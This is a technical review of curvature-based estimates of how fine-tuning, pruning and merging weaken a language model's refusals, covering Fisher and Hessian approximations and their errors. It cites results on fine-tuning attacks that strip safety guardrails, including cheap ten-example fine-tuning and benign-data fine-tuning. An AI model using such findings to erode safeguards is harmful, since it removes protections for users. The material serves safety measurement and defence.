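# How trustworthy are curvature-based estimates of safety loss from weight changes

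## What a curvature-based estimate of safety loss is

A large language model computes its answers using several billion adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set them by training, and late in training they teach the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for working malware. Other people often change the weights afterwards. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, pruning sets some weights to zero to make the model cheaper to run, and merging averages the weights of several models. Each of these changes can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A curvature-based estimate is a formula that uses measurements of the original model to predict how much a change will weaken its refusals.

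A small amount of fine-tuning can do a lot of damage to a model's safety. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, reported that fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to compromise the safety guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless training data can also cause damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no unsafe answers to a set of harmful test prompts. Afterwards, it gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of them. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell much less, from 66.5% to 52.5%.

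That 85.7% is an attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe answer. A judge, usually another language model, decides which answers count as unsafe. The term comes from work on jailbreaks, where an attacker rewrites the prompt to get around the refusal, but usage varies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reserves it for rewritten prompts and calls the rate for unmodified prompts the "baseline unsafe-response rate". In research on fine-tuning, the "attack" is usually the change of weights, and the prompts are not modified.

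### Loss, slope and curvature

A curvature-based estimate uses a loss, which measures how badly a model does on chosen data and changes smoothly with the model's weights. It doesn't use the attack success rate because that is a count, which has no useful derivatives. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a target answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats and is 0 at probability 1 and 0.69 at probability one half.

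The gradient of the loss gives one slope per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure curvature, or how those slopes change as the weights move. Near a minimum, higher curvature means the loss rises more steeply as the weights move away. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to write out, so practical estimates use diagonal approximations or layer-by-layer ones such as K-FAC.

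Write θ for the original weights, Δ for the change, g for the gradient at θ and H for the Hessian at θ. A Taylor expansion then gives the loss at the new weights:

L(θ + Δ) = L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ + remainder

The term gᵀΔ multiplies the slope for each weight by the change in that weight and adds up the results. The term ½ ΔᵀHΔ does the same with curvature and squared distance, and it includes interactions between weights. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the length of Δ, so it is negligible for a small enough move. How the formula relates to safety depends on the choice of L, and researchers have made two different choices.

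### Divergence from the original model

The first choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Given a harmful prompt, the original model assigns a probability p(y) to each possible answer y, and the changed model assigns q(y). The KL divergence is the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over answers drawn from the original model. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Guo and colleagues average it over harmful prompts and use the result to measure lost safety.

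Before any weight change, the two models are identical, so the divergence between them is zero. Its gradient there is also exactly zero, whatever the model. The gradient of −log q(y) is −∇q(y)/q(y). Averaging this over the original model's answers means multiplying by p(y) and summing over y. Since p(y) equals q(y) before the change, the two cancel, leaving −Σ∇q(y), which is minus the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

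The second derivative of −log q(y) has two parts: the outer product ∇log q(y) ∇log q(y)ᵀ, and −∇²q(y)/q(y). The second part averages to zero for the same reason as before. The first part remains, and its average is the Fisher matrix F, the average outer product of log-probability gradients with outputs sampled from the model itself. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019), a paper on optimization, makes the same identification: the Hessian of the KL divergence is exactly the Fisher matrix. The expansion becomes

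KL = ½ ΔᵀFΔ + remainder

and the first term on the right is the quadratic estimate. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, derives it with the two models in swapped roles. KL divergence is not symmetric, so for large changes the swap matters, but the quadratic terms are identical.

Because F has no negative curvature, this version of the estimate can never show an improvement in safety. If extra safety training makes a model refuse more often, the KL divergence from the original model rises, just as it does when the model stops refusing.

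### Loss on reference safe answers

The second choice is to collect harmful prompts with approved reference answers, mostly refusals, and measure how much probability the model gives to those answers. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) define safety loss as the drop in the average log-probability of the reference answers. They arrive at the same ½ ΔᵀFΔ, but they must also assume that, for every prompt, the original model's distribution over answers is exactly the reference distribution. They describe this assumption as idealized.

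If the reference answers don't follow the model's own output distribution, the gradient need not be zero, and the first-order term gᵀΔ stays in the formula. The Hessian also no longer equals the Fisher matrix, because the term that averages to zero over the model's own answers doesn't do so over answers from another source. This mismatch can occur even when a model refuses every test prompt. For example, if the model refuses curtly but the reference answers are long and apologetic, a step towards longer apologies lowers the loss without changing safety.

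Springer and colleagues offer a weaker condition in an appendix. It requires only that, for every sufficiently small weight change, the loss rises by at least the quadratic estimate minus a cubic allowance. This condition still implies a zero gradient. If the gradient were not zero, a small step down the slope would lower the loss roughly in proportion to the length of the step, and for short steps a cubic allowance is too small to cover that decrease.

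The straightforward fix is to keep the gradient term gᵀΔ. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) does this for pruned networks, where older methods assumed that training had converged and the gradient was zero.

### A worked example

Take a model with only two weights that do not interact. The curvature is 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Fine-tuning moves the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.5. The quadratic estimate is

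½ × 100 × 0.01² + ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.005 + 0.125 = 0.13 nats

Nearly all of the predicted rise comes from the second weight, the flat direction. The loss is a hundred times as sensitive to the first weight, but the second moved fifty times as far, and the formula squares the distance. Ranking the directions by curvature alone would have wrongly put the first weight ahead of the second.

Now suppose the loss is measured on reference answers, with the same curvatures but a slope of −0.3 along the second weight. The first-order term is −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15. Adding the quadratic term of 0.13 gives −0.02, so the loss falls slightly, whereas the quadratic term alone would give a rise. This cannot happen with KL divergence, because its slope at the starting weights is zero by construction.

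### What has to be true

The formula gives a useful number about safety only if several things hold at once:

- The curvature matrix is accurate. The derivation calls for answers sampled from the model. Guo and colleagues set out their theory with that matrix, but what they measure is an empirical Fisher, which uses fixed refusals as the targets. They compute it from 100 prompts and separately for each block of weights, so interactions between blocks drop out.
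- The move is small. Doubling Δ multiplies the quadratic term by four and a cubic remainder by eight, so the part left out grows faster than the part kept. Martens, discussing quadratic models in optimization, warns that one which is accurate at the starting point "may quickly become a severe underestimate" further along.
- The gradient is zero wherever the formula leaves it out. KL divergence guarantees this at the original weights. A loss on reference answers does not.
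- The chosen data represent safety. A Fisher matrix computed on requests for weapons instructions carries little information about medical advice or harassment unless the same weights govern all of them. Springer and colleagues allow for this in their theory by treating alignment as a set of separate skills, each with its own data and its own Fisher matrix.
- The loss tracks behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 99% of the time, and a change of weights produces a KL divergence of 0.13 nats on that prompt. If the whole divergence lies in the choice between refusing and complying, refusals can fall to about 84%. If it lies in the phrasing of the refusals, they stay at 99%.

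Even a perfect Fisher matrix doesn't help if the weights have moved too far for the quadratic approximation to hold, and a method that predicts the loss perfectly may still predict refusals poorly. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues write in *The Geometry of Forgetting* that the degradation from any update "equals exactly" the quadratic form, adding in parentheses that this holds under the standard second-order approximation. The equality is therefore exact for the approximated loss, and experiments are needed to show how close that is to the actual loss.

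### Auditing a change and forecasting one

The formula needs Δ, whether it is used for an audit or a forecast. In an audit, the weights have already changed, so the auditor can calculate Δ exactly by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. In a forecast, training has not happened yet, so the forecaster must first predict Δ from the original model, the training data and the training settings.

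Forecasting the weight change Δ is a hard problem in its own right. The crudest guess is that the weights will move straight down the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss. But the gradient changes direction as the weights move, and Springer and colleagues base their theory on this change, which can bend a run that starts in a harmless direction into a sensitive one. The formula also magnifies errors in Δ. If the forecast has the right direction but half the right length, the estimated safety loss is a quarter of what it should be.

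Randomness in training also limits forecasts of safety loss. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained for four passes over a benign dataset complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests depending on the seed. A forecast made from the data and settings has to give the same answer for all five runs, while an audit starts from each run's own weights and so could give different answers.

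The literature does not always distinguish forecasts from audits. Springer and colleagues present their Overlap Score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but it is an audit, because they compute it from the weight changes of models they have already fine-tuned. It could still be useful before a release, but only after the training run is done. *GradShield* (2026) describes a forecast. It scores each training example by whether the update from that example would point against the gradient of a safety score. To save computation, it takes that gradient at the initial model, using a single safety prompt. The estimate uses no curvature, only the first-order term, which is zero by construction for KL divergence.

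### The right size and the right order

"Trustworthy" can also mean either that the predictions are the right size or only that they rank the candidates in the right order. A developer who accepts any merge with a predicted rise under 0.05 nats needs the right size, while one who wants the safest of ten candidate merges needs only the right order, which is much easier to get. If the predicted rises for three models are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 nats and the realized rises are 1, 2 and 4, every prediction is too small by a factor of ten, but the rank correlation, which measures agreement between two orderings from −1 to 1, is a perfect 1. The order can go wrong when the errors differ between candidates, for example when one run has moved much further from the original weights than another.

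Published results are often evidence about only one standard. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) ranked training examples by predicted risk, drew five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The attack success rate fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 settings. This is good evidence that the method gets the order right, but it doesn't test whether the predicted sizes are right. Batra and colleagues report a very high R² of 0.991 between predicted and actual degradation over 30 tasks on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. If this R² comes from a line fitted through the points, it would be just as high with every prediction ten times too small.

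### Why not simply test the changed model?

One should often test the fine-tuned model instead. A test measures refusals directly and needs none of the assumptions above about curvature or distance. Companies that sell fine-tuning already do this. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company checks every finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many examples in a category fail (OpenAI is now winding down the fine-tuning platform). Microsoft also evaluates fine-tuned models for harmful responses before making them available for deployment.

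Avoiding the cost of testing is a weaker reason to estimate safety loss when the alternative is a basic refusal test. Fraser and colleagues used 440 prompts and a 7-billion-weight model as the judge. For one changed model, computing a Fisher matrix may well take more work than running such a test. Some other evaluations are expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a bill of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs of AI agents across nine models and nine benchmarks.

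The argument for estimating safety loss instead of measuring it is stronger when there are many possible weight changes and only a few will be made. Nobody can test the removal of each of 8 billion weights, or train a model on every possible subset of a dataset to see which is safest. Once the curvature matrix has been computed, estimating the loss from each further candidate Δ takes only a multiplication. Unlike a count of refusals, the estimate is also smooth in the weights, so a developer can add it to the training loss as a penalty.

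Tests can also miss rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still produce dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Their remedy is to extrapolate from the test results. Curvature probably doesn't help much with this problem, since a Fisher matrix estimated from 100 prompts also relies on a small sample.

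Researchers check the estimate against a safety test, so errors in the test affect how accurate the estimate appears. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines how far a judge's mistakes can move the measured attack success rate from the true one. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in ten, a model that never answers unsafely will have a measured rate of 10%. If the judge makes that mistake more often with one model's style of refusal than with another's, the test can rank the two models in the wrong order, and an estimate that ranked them correctly would look wrong.

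## How curvature is approximated and what each approximation leaves out

The full curvature matrix F is too large to store, so researchers approximate it with something smaller, usually in several steps, each of which drops a particular kind of information. The table gives the storage needed at each step for a model with 8 billion weights. For simplicity, all the weights are assumed to be in matrices with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a common size in models of this scale.

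| Matrix | Numbers to store | What the step leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | Nothing |
| Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | How the network's output scores bend as the weights move |
| Empirical Fisher | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | Every answer except one fixed target per prompt |
| Layer blocks | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | Interactions between different weight matrices |
| EK-FAC | 24 billion | Interactions between a fixed set of directions inside each weight matrix |
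| K-FAC | 16 billion | The measured curvature along each of those directions |
| Diagonal approximation | 8 billion | All interactions between weights |
| Random projection, 4,096 dimensions per weight matrix | 8 billion | Small overlaps, which disappear in noise |

An auditor who already has Δ can compute ΔᵀFΔ without storing the matrix F, by averaging (gᵀΔ)² over answers sampled from the model, where g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. This gives the full quadratic estimate, with only sampling error. Approximations are useful when this method is too slow or doesn't work, such as when scoring the removal of each of 8 billion weights, or when multiplying by the inverse of F, as influence functions do to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output.

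### From the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix

A language model computes one raw score for every possible next token and then converts the scores u into probabilities. The loss depends on the weights only through these scores, and the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

H = average of JᵀH_uJ + average of Σₖ (∂L/∂uₖ) ∇²uₖ

J holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, and H_u is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. The part with J is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The remaining part contains ∇²uₖ, the curvature of the scores, and dropping it means treating the network as linear in its weights. For a model that outputs probabilities in this way, the Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices are the same.

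This step saves no storage, but the Gauss-Newton matrix never has negative curvature, which makes it easier to invert. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) points out that the dropped part can be positive or negative, so leaving it out can push an estimate either way. The dropped part is small when the model already predicts its targets almost perfectly, because ∂L/∂uₖ is then close to zero. It is also small in very wide networks, which behave almost linearly during training.

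For the KL divergence from the original model, the step introduces no error at the original weights, because the Hessian there is the Fisher matrix. For a loss on reference answers, ∂L/∂uₖ is zero only if the model is certain of the reference answer.

### Sampled answers and fixed answers

The Fisher matrix averages ggᵀ over answers sampled from the model, while the empirical Fisher averages it over answers from a dataset, which in safety work are usually written refusals. The name "empirical Fisher" is confusing because an empirical estimate of the Fisher matrix would use sampled answers, and because many statisticians use the name for the Fisher matrix computed on a fixed set of inputs.

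Martens warned in 2014, in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful as a curvature matrix. Five years later, Kunstner, Hennig and Balles examined the arguments in its favour in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. Their simplest counterexample is least-squares regression. If f is the prediction and r is the prediction minus the target, the matrices are

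Fisher = Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ and empirical Fisher = Σ r² ∇f ∇fᵀ

As the fit improves, the residual r and the empirical Fisher both go to zero, while the Fisher matrix stays nonzero and approaches the Hessian.

The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher can give different curvature estimates for refusals. Suppose a model either refuses a harmful prompt, with probability p, or complies, and p is the logistic function of a single score z. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for refusing and −p for complying. The Fisher matrix averages the squares of both gradients, weighted by the probability of each answer, which gives p(1 − p). An empirical Fisher with refusals as targets uses only the refusal gradient, which gives (1 − p)².

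| Probability of refusing | Fisher matrix | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

When a model gives the target refusal a 99% probability, the empirical Fisher is 99 times too small, and at 10% it is nine times too large. A model that usually refuses is therefore likely to look much less fragile than it is. But if a model refuses reliably in different words from the target text, it gives that text a low probability, so the gradients are large and the empirical Fisher rises even though the refusals are secure.

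Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues of their empirical Fisher by about two orders of magnitude in most layers, and they concluded that alignment makes the safety geometry flatter. In the two-answer model, raising the probability of the target refusal from 50% to 95% lowers the empirical Fisher by a factor of 100 but the Fisher matrix by a factor of only about five. Greater confidence in the target answers could therefore explain much of the drop that Guo and colleagues measured.

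The empirical Fisher converges to the Fisher matrix if the model's distribution over answers matches the one that produced the data and there is enough data for the size of the model. People often defend the approximation by saying that the model fits the data well, but good performance isn't sufficient. In a logistic regression example in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, the empirical Fisher was accurate for a classifier that was right 73% of the time and badly wrong for misspecified classifiers that were right at least 85% of the time.

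The paper's remedy is to sample one answer per prompt from the model, which gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation. This works less well for a model that nearly always refuses. At a refusal rate of 99%, complying answers make up 1% of the samples but contribute 99% of the Fisher matrix. With 100 prompts and one sample each, there is a 37% chance of drawing no complying answer, and the estimate is then as small as the empirical Fisher. The Gauss-Newton formula partly avoids this problem because it uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those that would begin a complying answer.

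### One block per weight matrix

The next step drops the curvature between different weight matrices and keeps one block for each matrix. The dropped entries describe how similarly two layers' changes affect the model's output. Suppose fine-tuning changes 32 layers, and each layer's change shifts the log-probability of every sampled answer by 0.01 nats up or down. If all the layers shift each answer in the same direction, the total shift is 0.32 nats and the full quadratic estimate is ½ × 0.32² = 0.051 nats. With separate blocks, the estimate is ½ × 32 × 0.01² = 0.0016 nats, which is 32 times too small. If half the layers shift each answer up and the other half shift it down, the full estimate is zero, but the blocks still give 0.0016 nats.

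Fine-tuning trains all the layers to reduce one loss, so the effects of their changes on the output probably add up more often than they cancel. If so, a block-by-block estimate would tend to be too low. However, Hong and colleagues cite a result that the blocks between layers become relatively small as the number of possible outputs grows, and language models have tens of thousands of possible next tokens. The proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initial weights.

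### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Even one layer's block is too large to store. For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. K-FAC shrinks it by using the structure of the gradient. Let a be the vector of inputs to a layer, and let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. For a single example, the gradient for the weights consists of every entry of a multiplied by every entry of e. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) stresses that this much is exact and follows from the chain rule. The layer's Fisher block is therefore the average of aaᵀ ⊗ eeᵀ, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

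F_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of eeᵀ

For i inputs and o outputs, the storage falls from i²o² to i² + o².

The replacement is exact if the layer's input a and output gradient e are statistically independent, but in practice they aren't. For example, a layer with one weight might have an input and output gradient that are both 2 on half of the prompts and both 0 on the other half. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, so it is 4 or 0, and the average of its square, the true curvature, is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared output gradient, also 2, and gets 4, half the true curvature. If the output gradient were instead 2 only on the prompts where the input is 0, the true curvature would be 0 and K-FAC would still give 4. Transformers also apply the same weights to every token, so the gradient for one prompt is a sum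 of such products over its tokens, and K-FAC requires an extra assumption about how the tokens combine.

EK-FAC corrects part of the error. The eigenvectors of A are patterns of input, and the eigenvectors of S are patterns of output gradient. Pairing each input pattern with each output pattern gives a complete set of directions for the layer's weights. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction by multiplying an eigenvalue of A by an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC instead projects each example's gradient onto the direction and averages the squares, which gives the correct curvature along that direction. In the one-weight example, the result is 8. This method takes another pass over the data and one more stored number per direction.

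EK-FAC still takes its directions from A and S, and each direction pairs one input pattern with one output pattern. If the layer's sharpest direction mixes several pairs, no EK-FAC direction matches it, and measuring the curvatures more carefully doesn't help. EK-FAC also ignores interactions between its directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) overstates the improvement when it describes EK-FAC as fixing the independence assumption, because EK-FAC corrects only the sizes of the curvatures.

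The name K-FAC can refer to approximations of different matrices, depending on whether the averages come from sampled answers or fixed ones. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* notes that other programmers have reimplemented K-FAC with the empirical Fisher. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) matches each version to the curvature matrix it approximates so that programmers can test their code.

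Large-scale versions often leave out whole parts of the model as well. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights, but only for the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer. *Steering by Influence* has the same restriction. A quadratic estimate with this restriction would predict zero loss from any change to the attention weights alone, such as a LoRA update that touches only attention matrices.

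Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, simplify the approximation further for code models with 3 to 7 billion weights. They skip the eigenvalue correction, keep only the smaller of the two factors, and scale every gradient to length 1 before averaging. Their detector still separates malicious batches of prompts from harmless ones well in many settings. It only compares scores with a benign reference set, so it can tolerate errors of scale. A developer who needs a loss in nats can't use a matrix built this way, because the rescaling removes the units.

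### The diagonal approximation

The diagonal approximation keeps each weight's own curvature and sets everything else to zero. Take two weights with

F = [[4, 3.8], [3.8, 4]]

A matrix like this arises when the output depends mainly on the sum of the two weights. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount then changes very little. For the change (0.1, −0.1), the quadratic estimate is

½ × (4 × 0.01 − 2 × 3.8 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.01) = 0.002

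For (0.1, 0.1), the middle term is positive and the estimate is 0.078. The diagonal approximation drops the middle term and gives 0.04 for both changes, which is 20 times too high for one and about half the true value for the other. It also can't show which change is safer, although one causes 39 times as much loss.

With more weights, the diagonal estimate can be much less accurate. If n weights interact as strongly as possible and move together, the true increase in loss is n times the diagonal estimate, but it is zero if they move so that their effects cancel.

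The diagonal does better when the signs of the changes are random. The average of 0.002 and 0.078 is exactly 0.04, and this holds in general because the interaction terms average to zero when each weight is equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others. So the diagonal may be adequate for changes such as random rounding noise. Fine-tuning changes aren't random like this. Springer and colleagues make this point about their own baseline theory, which models updates as random directions and fails to predict how often benign fine-tuning damages safety.

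In the two-weight example, the curvature is 7.8 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), and the two directions don't interact, so a diagonal matrix on these axes is exact. EK-FAC is a diagonal approximation on axes computed from A and S. If those axes match the two directions, EK-FAC is exact too. If they are off by 45 degrees, as the original axes are here, it gives a curvature of 4 along each axis and makes the same mistakes as the plain diagonal.

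Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, directly measured the error of the diagonal approximation in a diffusion model they trained on handwritten digits. The model was small enough for its full empirical Fisher to fit in memory. The diagonal approximation had a relative error near 1.0 at every noise level they tested, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. They attribute this to the gradients of diffusion models nearly all lying along one line, which puts most of the matrix off the diagonal. This explanation depends on how diffusion models remove noise, so the result may not carry over to language models.

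### Random projection

In recent safety work, Springer and colleagues use random projection, which falls outside this sequence of methods. They flatten the gradient for each weight matrix into a vector and multiply it by a random matrix to reduce it to 4,096 numbers. They project the weight change the same way, and build the curvature matrix from the projected gradients on 100 safe answers. The answers come from a dataset, so the curvature matrix is an empirical Fisher.

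Projection preserves lengths and angles only approximately, and the error matters when the angles are close to 90 degrees. In the full space of 16.8 million dimensions, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. After projection to 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.016. An update with no real overlap with the safety gradients therefore gets about the same score as one with a true cosine of 0.016. The score uses squared overlaps, which are never negative, so this noise doesn't average out over layers. The noise also grows with the squared length of the update, so larger updates score higher even when they don't overlap with the safety gradients. Springer and colleagues name projection noise as one possible reason their score failed to flag a harmful dataset. They already had the weight changes, so they could have avoided the noise by computing gᵀΔ directly.

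Using only 100 answers causes a separate problem, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has curvature in at most 100 directions. Any weight change at right angles to all of them has a predicted safety loss of zero, whichever projection is used.

The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that projection roughly preserves distances between points. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to methods that invert the projected matrix. Without damping, these methods need at least as many projection dimensions as F has directions with non-zero curvature. With damping λ, the number needed depends on the effective dimension, which is the sum of λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ) over the eigenvalues λⱼ of F. Suppose F has ten eigenvalues of 10 and 10,000 eigenvalues of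 0.001. Without damping, the projection needs at least 10,010 dimensions. With damping of 1, the effective dimension is about 19, and the projection needs some multiple of that, depending on the accuracy wanted.

### How much error each step adds

Hong and colleagues measured the error from each step of approximation between the Hessian and K-FAC. They trained fully connected networks with tanh activations on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks were small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian and every approximation to it. To test each approximation, they multiplied the gradient v of a training example by the inverse of the approximate matrix, then by the exact Hessian. A perfect approximation would return v, so the error is the squared distance between the result and v, divided by the squared length of v.

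They also tested whether lower error made influence functions more accurate. For each setting, they trained 50 networks on each of 100 random halves of the training data. They scored accuracy as the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of leaving out the missing data.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the step's share of the total added error, in percent. The second is its share of the total fall in attribution quality.

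| Layers, width, epochs | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | To layer blocks | To EK-FAC | To K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 10 | 3.5 / 71.6 | 6.7 / 13.1 | 29.6 / −2.3 | 60.2 / 17.6 |
| 8, 16, 100 | 2.6 / 19.4 | 12.6 / 26.3 | 26.8 / 30.4 | 58.1 / 24.0 |
| 8, 16, 1,000 | 0.04 / 5.2 | 8.3 / 47.0 | 50.7 / 8.7 | 41.0 / 39.2 |
| 1, 16, 100 | 0.1 / 11.7 | 6.6 / 8.8 | 28.5 / 33.8 | 64.8 / 45.6 |
| 4, 16, 100 | 0.2 / 39.7 | 9.2 / 25.0 | 38.6 / 11.7 | 52.0 / 23.6 |
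| 1, 32, 100 | 1.3 / 11.8 | 19.9 / 47.3 | 9.1 / 10.0 | 69.7 / 30.9 |
| 1, 64, 100 | 3.8 / 18.6 | 21.6 / 25.4 | 39.2 / 20.8 | 35.4 / 35.2 |
| 1, 128, 100 | 9.2 / 14.5 | 19.9 / 42.8 | 26.2 / 10.5 | 44.8 / 32.2 |

Hong and colleagues describe some of the quality figures as percentage points, but each set of four adds up to 100, so they are shares. They don't measure the size of the total, which shrank considerably during training. By 1,000 epochs, all the methods differed less in both error and attribution quality.

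The paper identifies the mismatch in K-FAC's eigenvalues as the main source of error, and the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC adds the most error in six of the eight settings. The exceptions are the one-layer network of width 64 and the network trained for 1,000 epochs. In the latter, the step from layer blocks to EK-FAC contributes more of the error, 50.7% against 41.0%. That error comes from inaccurate eigenvectors, which the eigenvalue correction can't fix. Greater depth makes the eigenvectors less accurate and strengthens the curvature between layers. The share of error from dropping that curvature roughly doubles between one layer and eight.

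Methods with lower approximation error also had better attribution, but an approximation step's share of the error poorly predicts how much it reduces attribution quality. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix added only 3.5% of the error but caused 71.6% of the loss in attribution quality. After 1,000 epochs, the step to EK-FAC added half of the error but caused less than a tenth of the loss in quality.

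The experiment also tests the inverse of the curvature matrix, while the quadratic estimate of safety loss uses the matrix itself. Suppose the true curvatures along two directions are 100 and 0.02, and an approximation gives 100 and 0.01. For a move of 0.1 along each direction, the quadratic estimate is 0.50005 instead of 0.5001, a negligible error. But in the inverse, the entry for the flatter direction is 100 instead of 50. So the table may overstate how much errors in flat directions affect a quadratic estimate, unless the weights move a long way along those directions.

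It is hard to say which row a large language model most resembles. It has finished training, like the networks in the 1,000-epoch row, but its loss stays well above zero because text is unpredictable, and in that respect it resembles a network early in training. The networks in the experiment also have at most eight layers, and Hong and colleagues note that they didn't test attention, embeddings or weight sharing, which are features of transformers. They also didn't test the empirical Fisher or the diagonal approximation. The finding that curvature between layers grows with depth is the most likely to carry over, because it follows from more layers acting on the same output.

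### Measurements in language models

Nobody can store the exact Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights, so studies of large models mostly compare one approximation with another. The closest to a safety estimate is *LSVD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses K-FAC to predict how much compressing a model's weights will raise the loss. *LSVD* tests K-FAC on LLaVA-v1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images, by dividing the total curvature in the empirical Fisher by the total in K-FAC for each attention head's query weights. The ratio was close to 1 for some heads but exceeded 2 and approached 3 for others in several layers, where K-FAC gave as little as about a third of the empirical Fisher's total. The ratio also varied between heads in the same layer.

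Uneven errors like these can reverse a ranking. Suppose K-FAC predicts a rise of 0.10 nats for one merge and 0.06 for another. If the first merge changes only heads with a ratio of 1, and the second only heads with a ratio of 3, the corrected predictions are 0.10 and 0.18. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about compression. It still uses K-FAC to decide what to cut within a head, but compares different heads and layers with scores based on the empirical Fisher. The paper's check is a limited measure of accuracy because the empirical Fisher has errors of its own, and a ratio of totals can hide larger errors along the direction in which the weights move.

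Evidence on leaving out the curvature between layers is more encouraging. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) reports on training language models with 150 million weights, using the Gauss-Newton matrix to choose each step. A version that treats each layer separately, ignoring the curvature between them, needed only 1.4 times as many steps as the full version to reach the same loss. But an optimizer can recover from a bad step because it measures the curvature again after each one, while a safety estimate applies one matrix to the whole weight change without correction.

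EK-FAC's advantage over K-FAC is less clear in language models than in the digit networks. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and used influence functions to look for the training examples behind particular facts and grammatical rules. EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction didn't clearly improve their results, so they used K-FAC for the main experiments. They also compressed the gradients and turned every score into a cosine similarity, which removes errors in overall size. Their result supports using K-FAC to find relevant examples, but gives little evidence about whether it can predict a loss in nats.

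None of these studies compares ½ ΔᵀFΔ under each approximation with its full value for a fine-tuned language model. The comparison would take fairly little compute, because the full value can be computed from the average of (gᵀΔ)² without storing F.

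## Predicted and realized loss in pruned networks

Pruning is the cleanest test of the quadratic estimate because the weight change Δ is known exactly. Setting weight k to zero changes it by −θₖ, and the loss can be measured before and after. Any difference between the predicted and realized loss changes comes from the formula, the curvature matrix or the data sample used to compute it, rather than from an error in forecasting Δ.

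Even so, pruning studies usually report only the accuracy of the finished network. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* stated in 2020 that almost no studies reported the change in loss, although the methods are designed to minimize it, and cited one recent exception.

### Optimal Brain Damage

One of the first pruning methods to use curvature dates from around 1990. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, define the saliency of a weight as the rise in loss that results from deleting it. They start from the Taylor expansion and simplify it with three assumptions:

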